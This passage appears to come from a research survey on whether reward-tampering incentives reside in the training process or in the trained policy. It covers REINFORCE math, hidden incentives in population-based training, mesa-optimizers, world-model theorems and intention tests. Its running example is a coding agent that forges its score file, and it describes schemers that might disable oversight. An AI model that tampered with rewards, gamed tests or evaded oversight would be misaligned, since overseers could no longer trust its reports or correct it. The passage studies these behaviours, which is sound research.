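The remaining disagreement is about the division between training process and policy, and some of it is about names. The post *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* recommends "policy" for the trained system, because "agent" assumes that training produced one. Roman Leventov, commenting on the post by Kenton and colleagues, prefers "RL agent" for the physical object that acts, since "policy" could mean either an abstract description of behavior or its stored encoding.

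The division also affects the tests' results. If D̃ stands for the network's complete mapping from inputs to actions, reading a note can't change D̃, and the policy's response appears only as the object-level arrow N → D. If D̃ stands for the plan the network follows after reading the note, the same response is a change in D̃.

The retraining test has a similar ambiguity. Suppose accurate notes accompany every task and training covers the full range of t. The best policy is then "tamper if t is above 0.6", however often each value occurs, so the retraining test shows no response when those frequencies change. But if we define the policy as what the agent does at the current t, lowering t from 0.9 to 0.1 changes the policy from tampering to working. An analyst has to choose one of these definitions before the test can give an answer.

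## The view that the incentive belongs to the training process

Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when the effects of its actions changed. A network with fixed weights usually doesn't meet this condition, but the process that trained it does. On this view, an incentive to tamper with reward belongs to the training process, and the network only carries out the behavior it learned.

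### The thermostat and its designers

A thermostat won't adapt if someone alters its heater to cool the room, but designers who knew about the alteration would probably have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is an agent only when considered together with its creation process. They treat reinforcement learning the same way, because most trained policies would change only if the developers retrained them in a different environment. People usually count as agents without including their creation process, because they can adapt once someone tells them that the heater now cools.

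Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, we have to look at a thermostat's history to find out whether it is pursuing anything. They admit that this is inconvenient but consider it an important insight, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. The thermostat's wiring suits the heater because someone chose it with the heater in mind. If we ignore that choice, the thermostat looks no different from the rock that blocks a pipe by accident. Kenton and colleagues criticize a rival definition by Orseau and colleagues, which counts a system as an agent if an objective gives a compact description of its behavior. Because that definition depends only on what the system actually does, it can wrongly classify the rock as an agent.

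Training produced a policy that edits its score file, rather than one that does the task, because the edits earned more reward. This explanation holds whether or not the network represents reward.

### Reward as reinforcement

The way reinforcement learning changes a network also supports this view. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward strengthens certain behavior, and that a network trained with reward need not come to value reward. Sam Ringer's post *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (December 2022) makes the same point.

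Turner's essay is about policy-gradient algorithms, and one of the simplest of these is REINFORCE. After each action a, it updates the network's weights θ as follows:

new θ = θ + α × R × ∇ log π(a).

Here π(a) is the probability the policy gave to the action, and ∇ log π(a) is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. The learning rate α is a small constant. The reward R determines how far the weights move. The training program uses R in the update, and the network doesn't need to receive R as an input.

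We can apply this to the coding agent that either works or tampers. Suppose that a single weight sets its probability p of tampering. The average update is then

α × p(1 − p) × (average reward for tampering − average reward for working).

If p is 0.5 and forgeries survive 90% of the time, the average update is α × 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.075α, which makes tampering more likely. If forgeries survive 10% of the time, the average update is α × 0.25 × (0.1 − 0.6) = −0.125α, which makes tampering less likely. The learned policy therefore depends on how often forgeries survive, even though the policy is a single number that can't represent anything about forgeries.

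In a mechanized graph, this dependence is the edge F̃ → D̃, and the policy's dependence on the reward rule is the edge R̃ → D̃. Turner's argument is compatible with both edges, since reinforcement produces them, but he denies that they show how the trained policy chooses. He defines a "reward optimizer" as a system that reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. The edge R̃ → D̃ shows that a different reward rule would have led to a different policy, but not that the policy has that preference once its weights are fixed.

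Turner also claims that reward should not be understood as a utility function, because it doesn't express how good an outcome is. Kenton and colleagues disagree, in that their algorithm would label the reward a utility because R̃ → D̃ is terminal. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since they apply the label to a system that includes the training process, and partly a factual one about how well training optimizes. Their correctness theorem assumes that agents play a best response. Turner points out that the theorems guaranteeing an optimal policy don't apply to realistic training, because they require far more exploration than any real system could do, and an AI that tried every available action at least once would quickly destroy itself.

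Exploration matters because the average update depends on how often the agent tampers. If the coding agent tampers once in a thousand episodes, the average push toward tampering is about 250 times weaker than at p = 0.5. If it never tampers, there is no push, and a change in how often forgeries survive has no effect on the policy. In that case even the training process has no working incentive to tamper, although the influence diagram still contains the path. This supports Turner's suggestion to keep the means of tampering away from a system until it can model what tampering would do to it.

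### Does selection for reward produce a desire for reward?

Turner gives the example of a robot that puts trash in a can and a person who rewards it by pressing a button. Training strengthens whatever processing led to the action, which was probably about trash. If the robot later learns what the button does, it will still have no history of acting for the sake of button presses. It may even avoid pressing the button, because the resulting reinforcement would make it care less about trash.

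Turner disputes the argument that training, because it selects for high reward, should select networks that seek it. He replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing people who mainly want to maximize it. He also points out that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as door color in the mazes where every door was red.

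This argument is weaker when an agent can get reward during training without doing the task. If a coding agent explores tampering and its forgeries usually survive, training favors an agent that does whatever brings reward over one that always does the task. But a network that aims for a score file reading "pass" gets just as much reward, so a high score doesn't show that the network seeks reward.

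Critics have also questioned how many algorithms the argument covers. The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites a reply by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle which ones. In 2023 Turner added a note to his essay restricting its argument to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. The argument is harder to apply to an algorithm that plans by predicting the reward of each possible action, because those predictions guide its choices even after learning stops.

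The argument also treats training and action as more separate than they are in some systems. *Two notions of a goal* points out that in a system that keeps learning, as people do, both happen at once.

Turner has since revised part of his case. He had argued that a system would learn to value other things before it knew about reward, so reward-seeking would have little chance to become its main goal. In a follow-up post, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he withdraws this argument for language models, because they learn the concept of reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously. He also classifies most of what people call reward hacking, such as writing the expected test answers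 directly into a program, as unintended solutions rather than attempts to control the reward signal.

One reply to that post suggests an intermediate position, that models such as OpenAI's o3 seem to try to "solve the task", but in a sense closer to what earns reward than to what people intended, so tampering with test code can count as a solution. Another commenter doubted that the distinction matters, since a deployed system usually has no reward signal to overwrite. Others answered that future systems may continue to receive reward while in use, and that the distinction affects which safeguards developers should prioritize. Protecting the reward function becomes more important if a model would pursue the literal reward.

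### The same reward with an outer loop

If the incentive belongs to the training process, changing that process should be able to change behavior while the reward stays the same. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a learning system changes the distribution of its own inputs. For example, a news recommender can raise its accuracy by driving away users who are hard to predict, as well as by predicting clicks better.

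"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" defines an incentive for a behavior as present if the behavior would improve performance. The incentive is hidden from a learner that would not learn the behavior more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. An influence diagram can show that an incentive may be present, but whether it is hidden depends on the learning algorithm. One way to hide the incentive is to make the learner myopic, so that it optimizes only its immediate reward and gains nothing from improving its future inputs.

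Their main test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous action. It receives the following rewards.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by half a point and lowers the next round's by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −1/2. The policy is a single number that sets the probability of defecting, and the agent observes nothing. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent with REINFORCE and gave future rewards no weight, so it should learn to defect.

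They then added an outer loop called population-based training. Many learners train in parallel, and after a set number of steps, the outer loop replaces the worst 20% with copies drawn from the best 20%. It also randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner is still trained to maximize only its immediate reward, and the outer loop ranks learners only by their reward on the last step.

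Agents trained without the outer loop almost always learned to defect, while agents trained with it often learned to cooperate, especially when the population was large and the outer loop ran frequently. Cooperation appeared even when the outer loop ran after every step, which is surprising because the loop then measured performance over only a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the loop was exploiting a correlation between an agent's current and previous actions. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it is now receiving the benefit. A steady cooperator therefore earns 0 on each step and a steady defector earns −1/2, so the outer loop copies the cooperator, even though defecting earns either agent more on that step than cooperating.

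Two further experiments distinguished this explanation from a longer time horizon. In one, the outer loop was a second REINFORCE algorithm that maximized the total reward over a set number of steps, and cooperation appeared only when that number was greater than one. The other had no outer loop and trained agents by Q-learning, which estimates the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. This algorithm was also set to ignore future rewards, yet in three of five runs the agents continued to cooperate about 80% to 90% of the time. The estimates mix the effect of the current action with that of the previous action, which was usually the same.

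A supervised learning test gave similar results. The learner predicted two random numbers, both with an average of 0, so predicting 0 for each was best in any single round. But if its second prediction was above 0.5, the first number was exactly 0 in the next round. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round and removes the first number's variance from the error in the next. Ordinary training did not produce these predictions, but population-based training often did.

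These experiments offer unusually clear evidence for locating an incentive in the training process. In them, a rule determines the next round's state from the current round's action. If a coin flip replaced that rule, cooperating would bring no later benefit. An ideal myopic learner would defect under either rule, so there is no mechanism edge from the rule to its policy. Adding an outer loop that favors cooperators under the original rule creates the edge, because the loop would favor defectors under the coin flip. The incentive can't be in the trained policy, because the policy is a single number with no inputs and can't respond to anything.

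### From unit tests to recommenders

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing a user an article increased that type of user's interest in the topic, and users came back more often when the recommendations matched their interests. Both effects were built into the simulation, so the experiment tested whether the outer loop would amplify them. Over 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy faster and also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. Within a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up almost the whole audience.

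More accurate recommenders might change their users more for reasons unrelated to the outer loop, so Krueger and colleagues also compared systems at the same accuracy. Systems trained with the outer loop caused larger shifts in users than the others when accuracy was above 60%, and smaller shifts when it was below. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive. This evidence is less direct than the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation immediately reveals the incentive.

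The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves the learners through parallel copies of the environment. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates then passes the benefit to whichever agent takes its place, so it gains no advantage when the outer loop compares them. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, but with ten learners and an outer loop that ran after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The method also requires copies that don't influence one another, and it did not work well in the recommender simulation.

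Farquhar and colleagues kept this kind of outer loop in their later recommender simulation but changed the score to a path-specific objective. This changes the incentive itself, while context swapping tries to hide it from the outer loop. The results of Krueger and colleagues also bear on one-step training methods such as MONA. If developers trained many such systems and kept those with the best long-term results, that selection could act as an outer loop and bring back the incentive.

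It is uncertain whether this happens in language model training. *AI Mistake Seeding* describes a hypothetical procedure that trains many models on AI-generated feedback, discards the worst, and repeats. If correcting a mistake scored better than answering correctly the first time, the procedure could favor models that make mistakes in order to correct them later, even though no single round of training rewards the mistakes. The post does not test this hypothesis with an experiment. *Feedback Loops with LLMs Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues) studies feedback that arises once language models are in use, which an account based only on training would not cover.

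### The behavioral selection model

Krueger and colleagues asked which behavior a training process selects. In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris asked the same question about motivations when they proposed the behavioral selection model. Mallen restates the model in a later post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*.

In this model, a trained AI contains "cognitive patterns", pieces of internal processing that influence its actions. A causal graph shows the possible consequences of the actions a pattern produces, including reward. One of these consequences is that the pattern survives training and influences behavior in deployment. We should expect the deployed system to contain the patterns whose actions do most to bring this about.

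Mallen's graph follows events in time order, from an action through its reward to the makeup of a later policy. A mechanized graph compresses this sequence into edges such as R̃ → D̃, as in the bandit construction. It therefore shows which features of training the policy depends on, while Mallen's graph also shows the steps along the way that a pattern could be aiming for.

Mallen describes three kinds of pattern that could do well under selection. In the case of the coding agent, they would lead to the same edits for different reasons:

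- A fitness-seeker values being selected, or something close to it such as reward, and edits the score file to get that.
- A schemer has some other long-term goal. It edits the file because a policy that training selects will have more power to pursue that goal later.
- A kludge is a collection of aims that happened to work in training, such as making the file read "pass". It need not represent reward or selection.

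Mallen considers the model quite predictive, especially in the short to medium term, but incomplete. It leaves out many of the concrete ways motivations could arise, and it assumes that a single behavior is best for getting selected. Most importantly, it doesn't cover how an AI's motivations might change as it reflects on them, which he thinks could be the main cause of its motivations. He also expects motivations to shift during deployment as AIs become better at remembering, communicating and continuing to learn. Much of human motivation comes from culture, and he thinks something similar could happen among AIs.

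### When several motivations fit the same selection

Mallen's three patterns also provide the most serious objection to locating the incentive only in training. All of them earn the same reward, so selection doesn't favor any of them, and even complete knowledge of the reward would not tell us which one the network has. Yet they could lead to very different behavior in deployment. A schemer may try to disable oversight when it has the chance. A fitness-seeker may look for ways to get a high score that never came up in training. A kludge is less likely to carry out an unfamiliar plan competently, because its aims were tuned to the training tasks. Mallen compares this to people, whose inherited motives served their ancestors but lead to varied behavior today. For example, some people pursue status more than others, and now seek it through job titles or social media followers.

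A defender can reply that this uncertainty is a reason to be careful about attributing goals to networks. The observed tampering is evidence that training favored tampering, but it supports a particular motive only if we add assumptions about how networks generalize. Turner uses the same uncertainty to argue against presuming that a highly rewarded network must seek reward. Knowing what training favored is also enough to predict behavior in situations like those in training, where all three patterns produce the same behavior.

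The reply is complete for the prisoner's dilemma policy, which is a single number and too simple to have a motive, but incomplete for a language model that can represent reward and read about changes in how to get it. Kenton and colleagues allow for such cases, saying only that learned policies are not agents "in general" and that the relevant agent "often" includes the creation process.

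## The view that the trained policy can hold the incentive itself

Kenton and colleagues' wording allows a trained policy to be an agent itself. The argument that a policy can be one starts from Hubinger and colleagues' distinction between what a system is optimized for and what the system itself optimizes for. For example, training optimizes an image classifier for low error, but the classifier doesn't usually search for anything when it labels a picture.

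### Learned optimizers

Hubinger and colleagues call the learning algorithm the base optimizer, because it searches through possible weights for ones that score well. The network it produces might also search, for example by comparing possible actions and taking the one that best meets some objective. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer. The system then contains two optimizers, and their objectives can differ.

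For the coding agent, the base optimizer compares sets of weights by the reward they earn. A mesa-optimizer would compare tampering to doing the task within a single episode, and would continue to do so after the developers switched off the training program. If its objective were reward, or anything else that tampering brings about, it would have an incentive to tamper that no longer depended on training.

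Hubinger and colleagues present this as a possibility and ask when training would lead to it. One plausible condition is variety in the training tasks. Suppose the survival rate of forgeries changes from day to day, and the agent can read a log of earlier attempts. Storing a separate habit for every possible log would take an enormous table. A rule that divides the number of surviving forgeries by the number of attempts and compares the result with 0.6 works for any log, including those never seen in training. Training may still produce something cruder, such as a handful of habits that cover the most common logs.

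### How fixed weights can adapt

A network with fixed weights computes new intermediate numbers, called activations, for each input, and these can hold information that training never supplied. If 3 of the last 30 forgeries in the log survived, the activations can represent a survival rate of 10%. Learning from the input without any change to the weights is called in-context learning.

Planning is a further step, in which the network uses such information to predict the result of each action and picks an action based on those predictions. A coding agent that did both would estimate the survival rate from the log, predict a reward of 0.1 for tampering and 0.6 for working, and do the work.

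Some evidence suggests that networks can carry a model of their surroundings in their activations. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point to a network that Li and colleagues trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its activations represented the state of the board. When the researchers altered this representation, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even for positions unlike any in its training data. The network only predicts moves, so this is evidence that it has an internal model that guides its outputs, not that it has a purpose.

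### What an agent must know to adapt

Roughly stated, Richens and Everitt's theorem is that any agent that copes well with a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

The setting is an influence diagram with one decision and one utility. The agent may observe only some of the chance variables. The theorem has three main assumptions:

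1. The decision doesn't affect any chance variable that affects the utility.
2. The best policy depends on the probabilities in the environment, so that there is something to adapt to.
3. The agent performs well under every "local intervention" and every mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable in a way that depends only on that variable's own value, for instance by fixing it at a constant or flipping it. A mixture applies several such changes, each with some probability.

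"Well" means with little regret, which is the shortfall in expected utility compared with the best possible policy. If σ is a change to the environment, π_σ the agent's policy under it and π*_σ the best one, the requirement is that for every σ

E[U | π_σ] ≥ E[U | π*_σ] − δ.

When δ = 0, the agent's policies determine the whole causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility. This holds for "almost all" environments, with exceptions where the probabilities happen to cancel out exactly.

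The coding task, as drawn earlier, breaks the first assumption because tampering changes the score file, which then affects the reward. We can redraw the task to fit by defining S as whether a forgery would survive in this episode and C as whether the agent's code would pass. Chance settles both before the agent acts. Tampering then gives a reward of 1 if S is true, working gives a reward of 1 if C is true, and the agent's choice affects neither variable. Tasks where tampering takes many steps are harder to redraw this way. Richens and Everitt expect their theorems to extend to such tasks, but they have not proved it.

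The proof recovers the environment's probabilities from the points at which the agent switches actions. Suppose a researcher knows the payoffs but not the survival rate t, and can only observe what an optimal agent does. The researcher mixes two situations. With probability q, forgeries survive at their usual rate and the agent's code always fails. With probability 1 − q, forgeries never survive and the code always passes. The agent acts optimally for the mixture but doesn't know which situation it is in. Tampering is worth qt and working is worth 1 − q, so the agent tampers if q is above 1/(1 + t). The researcher gradually raises q and notes when the agent switches from working to tampering. A switch at 0.526 means that t is 0.9, and a switch at 0.909 means that t is 0.1.

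To find the arrows, the researcher repeats this while holding other variables at different values. If the recovered survival rate is 0.95 when the backup server is busy and 0.5 when it is idle, there must be an arrow from the server's load to S. The proof works backwards from the utility in this way until it has covered all the utility's causes.

An agent with some regret switches less precisely. With δ = 0.05 and t = 0.9, it might switch anywhere between q = 0.5 and q = 0.553, so the researcher's estimate of t could be anything from 0.81 to 1. Richens and Everitt prove that when the regret is small, the errors grow in proportion to it, and that some weak arrows may become impossible to detect. They also show in simulations with 1,000 randomly generated environments that the procedure can recover a causal model from an agent's choices.

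They also prove the converse, that a causal model is enough to find good policies for any utility that depends on the same variables. An agent that learned how the scoring system works in order to do its task well would therefore have the information it needed to tamper. Whether it would tamper depends on its objective, which the theorem does not cover.

### Does the theorem allow retraining?

The proof needs only a map from each change in the environment to the agent's policy under that change. Richens and Everitt call this map a policy oracle. They state that it doesn't specify how the agent arrives at each policy, so that the theorem covers both methods that train on new data after a change and methods that don't.

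A series of retraining runs therefore qualifies. Developers could train the coding agent afresh for each mixture of situations and record whether the resulting policy tampers or works. They could infer t from the mixture at which the outcome switches, yet each policy would be a single fixed choice that encodes nothing about forgeries. The information would lie in the series as a whole, and it would come from training each policy in an environment where forgeries survive at a particular rate. On this reading, the theorem is compatible with the view that only the training process adapts.

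Richens and Everitt also draw a narrower conclusion about agents that adapt without retraining. Such an agent has a single policy that receives a description of the change as an input and has to meet the regret bound for every change. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had some treatment. The doctor can't experiment on the patients and has to work out how the treatment affects diseases and symptoms. A single policy that meets the bound for every change contains as much information as an approximate causal model.

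This second reading resembles the fixed-weights test, extended to every possible note about every variable. A coding agent that passed this extended test would have to encode how backups, files and rewards depend on one another. No experimenter will test that many notes, and no existing system is likely to pass them all. Richens and Everitt expect an agent robust to fewer changes to encode some causal knowledge, though less than the full model. A policy that responds correctly to one note about survival rates might encode nothing about what determines them.

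### World models in a single policy

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) starts from a single policy, so it doesn't need to consider retraining. The environment stays the same and the goal varies. The policy receives a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

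The environment has finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and reach, and its probabilities don't change over time. The policy has to achieve every goal of depth up to n with a probability of at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy alone then determines an estimate of each transition probability P, meaning the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

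√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.14 if the policy can handle goals of depth 11, and at most 0.045 if it can handle goals of depth 101.

This proof also relies on finding a switch in the policy's choice. The researcher has the policy try an action ten times and pick one of two goals, succeeding at most r times or succeeding more than r times. If the action works 90% of the time, the probability of more than eight successes is 0.74 and the probability of more than nine is 0.35, so as r increases, a good policy switches from the second goal to the first at r = 9. If the action works half the time, it switches at r = 5. More trials give a finer estimate of the action's success rate.

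Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on policies trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every policy failed completely on some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The proof covers only fully observed environments and deterministic policies. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to the conditions in its title.

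The 2025 theorem supports the view that a fixed policy can contain what it needs to tamper deliberately, but it is weaker support for the claim that any particular policy does so. Richens and colleagues point out that they prove a model exists in the policy, not that the policy plans with it, although they cite work by Bush and colleagues (2025) and others that suggests planning can emerge in networks built without an explicit model. They also prove that a policy can be optimal for every one-step goal without revealing anything about the transition probabilities. Choosing well between working and tampering is therefore no evidence of a world model when the choice takes only one step.

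A policy can also predict which variables will change together at the next step without having learned which causes which. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. A coding agent might learn that a "pass" in the score file and a reward tend to arrive together, and use this to pursue either one. It could still fail to predict that editing the file won't affect the reward once the reward comes from a separate copy.

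Finally, the policy in this theorem receives its goals from outside. Someone who asks such a policy to make the score file read "pass" may give it an incentive to tamper, even if training left it with no lasting goal involving scores or rewards.

### Testing a policy for intention

Knowing how to tamper is different from tampering on purpose, and two lines of work offer tests for purpose. One is the definition of intention by Ward and colleagues, under which an agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good once that action was guaranteed to bring the outcome about too. The full version also specifies the circumstances in which the guarantee holds. Let π be the agent's policy and π̂ an alternative it could have followed. Let Y be a set of variables and W the circumstances in which someone fixes them at the values they would have had under π. The agent intends those outcomes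 if, for some π̂,

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y fixed in W],

and if the inequality fails for any smaller choice of Y or W. Requiring the smallest choice excludes side effects. It also excludes outcomes that would have happened anyway.

We can apply this to a coding agent that values reward and tampers when t = 0.9. There are four circumstances.

| Would a forgery survive? | Would the agent's code pass? | Probability | Tampering earns | Working earns |
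|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.54 | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | No | 0.36 | 1 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0.06 | 0 | 1 |
| No | No | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

Guaranteeing the reward in the second row alone raises the value of working from 0.6 to 0.96, more than the 0.9 that tampering earns. The agent therefore intentionally causes the reward only in the 36% of episodes where the forgery survives and its own code would have failed. In the first row, it would have got the reward either way. Ward and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a recommender earns reward for watch time and a user falls asleep with the app running. The recommender doesn't intentionally cause that viewing, because it would have happened whatever the recommender did.

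To use this definition, we need to know the agent's utility, its alternatives and its beliefs about cause and effect. Ward and colleagues illustrate the role of beliefs with a well-known case from philosophy. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis killed the man he wanted to kill, but not intentionally. In the same way, an agent that overwrites a file without realizing that it holds the score hasn't intentionally forged the score.

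Because researchers can rarely inspect a network's beliefs, Ward and colleagues add a behavioral definition. The experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. The experimenter doesn't need to know the agent's utility or have direct access to its beliefs, but the experimenter's causal model has to match the agent's. The two definitions agree if the agent is optimal under every intervention and switches policies whenever the alternative is at least as good.

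Like the 2024 theorem, the behavioral definition uses a policy oracle, so a training process that developers rerun after each change could satisfy it. To learn about a trained policy, the experimenter must keep its weights fixed, as in the CoinRun tests that Ward and colleagues reinterpret. CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin, normally at the far right. Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on such levels and then placed the coin directly in front of it. The agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behavior. An agent trained on levels with coins in many different places did change course, and Ward and colleagues conclude that it intended to get the coin.

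The second conclusion is less secure than the first. Training had already rewarded that agent for going to coins in many places, so its response could be a learned reaction, much like a coding agent's response to a familiar kind of note. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a very broad range of systems can count as having intentions under the behavioral definition, and that the definition fits best when a system is close to optimal.

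### Scoring goal-directedness

The other approach gives a score instead of a yes or no. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* defines maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) by how well the hypothesis that a policy pursues a utility U predicts its choices, compared with guessing at random:

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π[ Σ ( log π′(D | observations of D) − log(1 / number of options) ) ].

The sum is over the policy's decisions D, and the logarithms are natural. The comparison policies π′ cover every level of competence. Each achieves a certain expected utility and is otherwise as random as possible, which avoids further assumptions about how the agent behaves. With a single decision, such a policy picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × the option's expected utility). It chooses at random when β = 0 and gets closer to the optimal choice as β grows.

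The paper's example is a mouse that can tell which side the cheese is on and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 otherwise. The best-fitting comparison policy also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, so the average log-probability of its predictions is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from it also scores 0.69, because the measure doesn't distinguish maximizing the utility from minimizing it. The paper suggests making the score negative for policies that do worse than random.

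In a tampering case, the score depends heavily on which episodes we test. The table shows how two coding agents with fixed weights score for pursuing reward. One always tampers, and the other compares the survival rate stated in a note with the 0.6 it can earn by working.

| Policy | Every note gives a rate of 0.9 | Half the notes give 0.9 and half give 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Always tampers | 0.69 | 0 |
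| Uses the note | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In the first column, reward-seeking predicts tampering every time, and both policies always tamper. In the second, tampering is 0.3 better than working in half the episodes and 0.3 worse in the other half, so the hypothesis is no better than chance at predicting the first policy. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* acknowledges that MEG applies only to the situations in which we measure it. It suggests that watching how behavior changes under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from goals that merely fit the behavior so far, but leaves this to future work.

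If we don't know what a policy might be pursuing, we can compute its MEG score for every utility function that depends on a chosen set of variables and keep the highest. This is useful when we suspect that a recommender is influencing its users but can't say in which direction. However, MEG can't show that a policy pursues the reward for its own sake. The paper proves that if all of a policy's influence on one set of variables passes through another set, the policy scores at least as high for the second set as for the first. The coding agent influences its reward only through the test result and the score file, so it scores at least as high for those as for the reward.

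The paper's experiments use CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid on which an agent walks from the top left corner to a goal in the top right. A cliff runs along the top row between them, and wind sometimes pushes the agent an extra square upwards. The first experiment mixed random moves into a good policy, and the score fell towards zero as the share of random moves grew. The second made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The optimal policy's score for the true reward fell because more policies now did well on that reward, so doing well was weaker evidence of pursuing it. The score stayed high when the search covered many possible utility functions. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true reward did.

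The three tests differ in what they require.

| Test | The policy's utility | The policy's beliefs | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention, full definition | Needed | Needed | A model of the policy's alternatives |
| Intention, behavioral definition | Not needed | Must match the experimenter's causal model | Interventions that guarantee outcomes |
| MEG | A candidate utility, or a set of variables | Not needed | The ability to run policies in the environment |

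MEG doesn't need to represent a policy's beliefs because it builds its comparison policies from the way the environment really works. As a result, it can misjudge a policy that acts on false beliefs. For example, an agent that wants reward but disbelieves every note would always tamper and score 0 in the mixed episodes. The procedure from Richens and colleagues might recover such beliefs. If a policy has its own model and acts almost optimally according to it, the procedure returns that model, even if it is inaccurate. But whether the policy has a model is part of what is in dispute.

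### Language models

Ward and colleagues tested their behavioral definition on GPT-4. They treated the prompt as the environment and changed it to guarantee an outcome. In one conversation, a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. Its advice changed once help was guaranteed, so by the definition GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

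In another conversation, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped when the user mentioned a banana and carried on when the user mentioned an apple. When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first steered the conversation towards monkeys. Its weights were fixed throughout, so the goal and the adaptation to it came through the prompt.

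Another example shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had wanted the user to learn how to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations: GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the mention of it may have changed how GPT-4 weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. The fixed-weights test needs its control note because added text can change a model's behavior in such ways.

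These are single conversations, and Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how far language models meet the definition's assumptions. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses controlled tasks. In its Blocksworld environment, a model works with three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 centimeters high. It can reason in writing before each action, such as stacking or measuring a block. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, and the model is told that repeated measurements give a better estimate.

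This setup can distinguish low effort from low ability, which a low score alone can't do. Suppose that one block is 7 centimeters high and another 7.5. A model that measures each block once will rank them correctly about 69% of the time, while one that averages 16 measurements of each will do so about 97% of the time. If a model that can average numbers stops after one measurement, it isn't using its full ability. Since the goal comes from the instructions, such tasks measure how hard a model works at what someone asks of it. They don't show whether reinforcement learning has given it a goal of its own, such as reward.

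*Measuring Goal-Directedness* warns that applying MEG directly to a language model's text would reveal little, because some utility function rewards exactly the text the model writes. The measurement has to refer to something the text causes, such as a file's contents or a user's decision.

### The choice of utility and variables

The need to choose such variables leads to the objection in the title of *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025). If the score depends on which utility and variables an observer picks, the purpose may come from the observer. The CliffWorld policies looked less directed when the observer used the true reward than when the observer searched for a better fit. The level of detail also matters, since recording an outcome as yes or no can give a different score from recording it on a fine scale. Richens and colleagues add that classical theorems in decision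 theory may let us assign beliefs and a utility function even to a policy that acts at random.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* acknowledges that its scores depend on the chosen variables and treats them as measures of evidence. A high score means that these variables provide evidence of a goal, while a low score may only mean that the observer left out the variable that matters. The paper follows Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behavior. As an alternative to leaving out the policy's own actions, it mentions penalizing complicated utility functions to rule out goals invented to fit the behavior.

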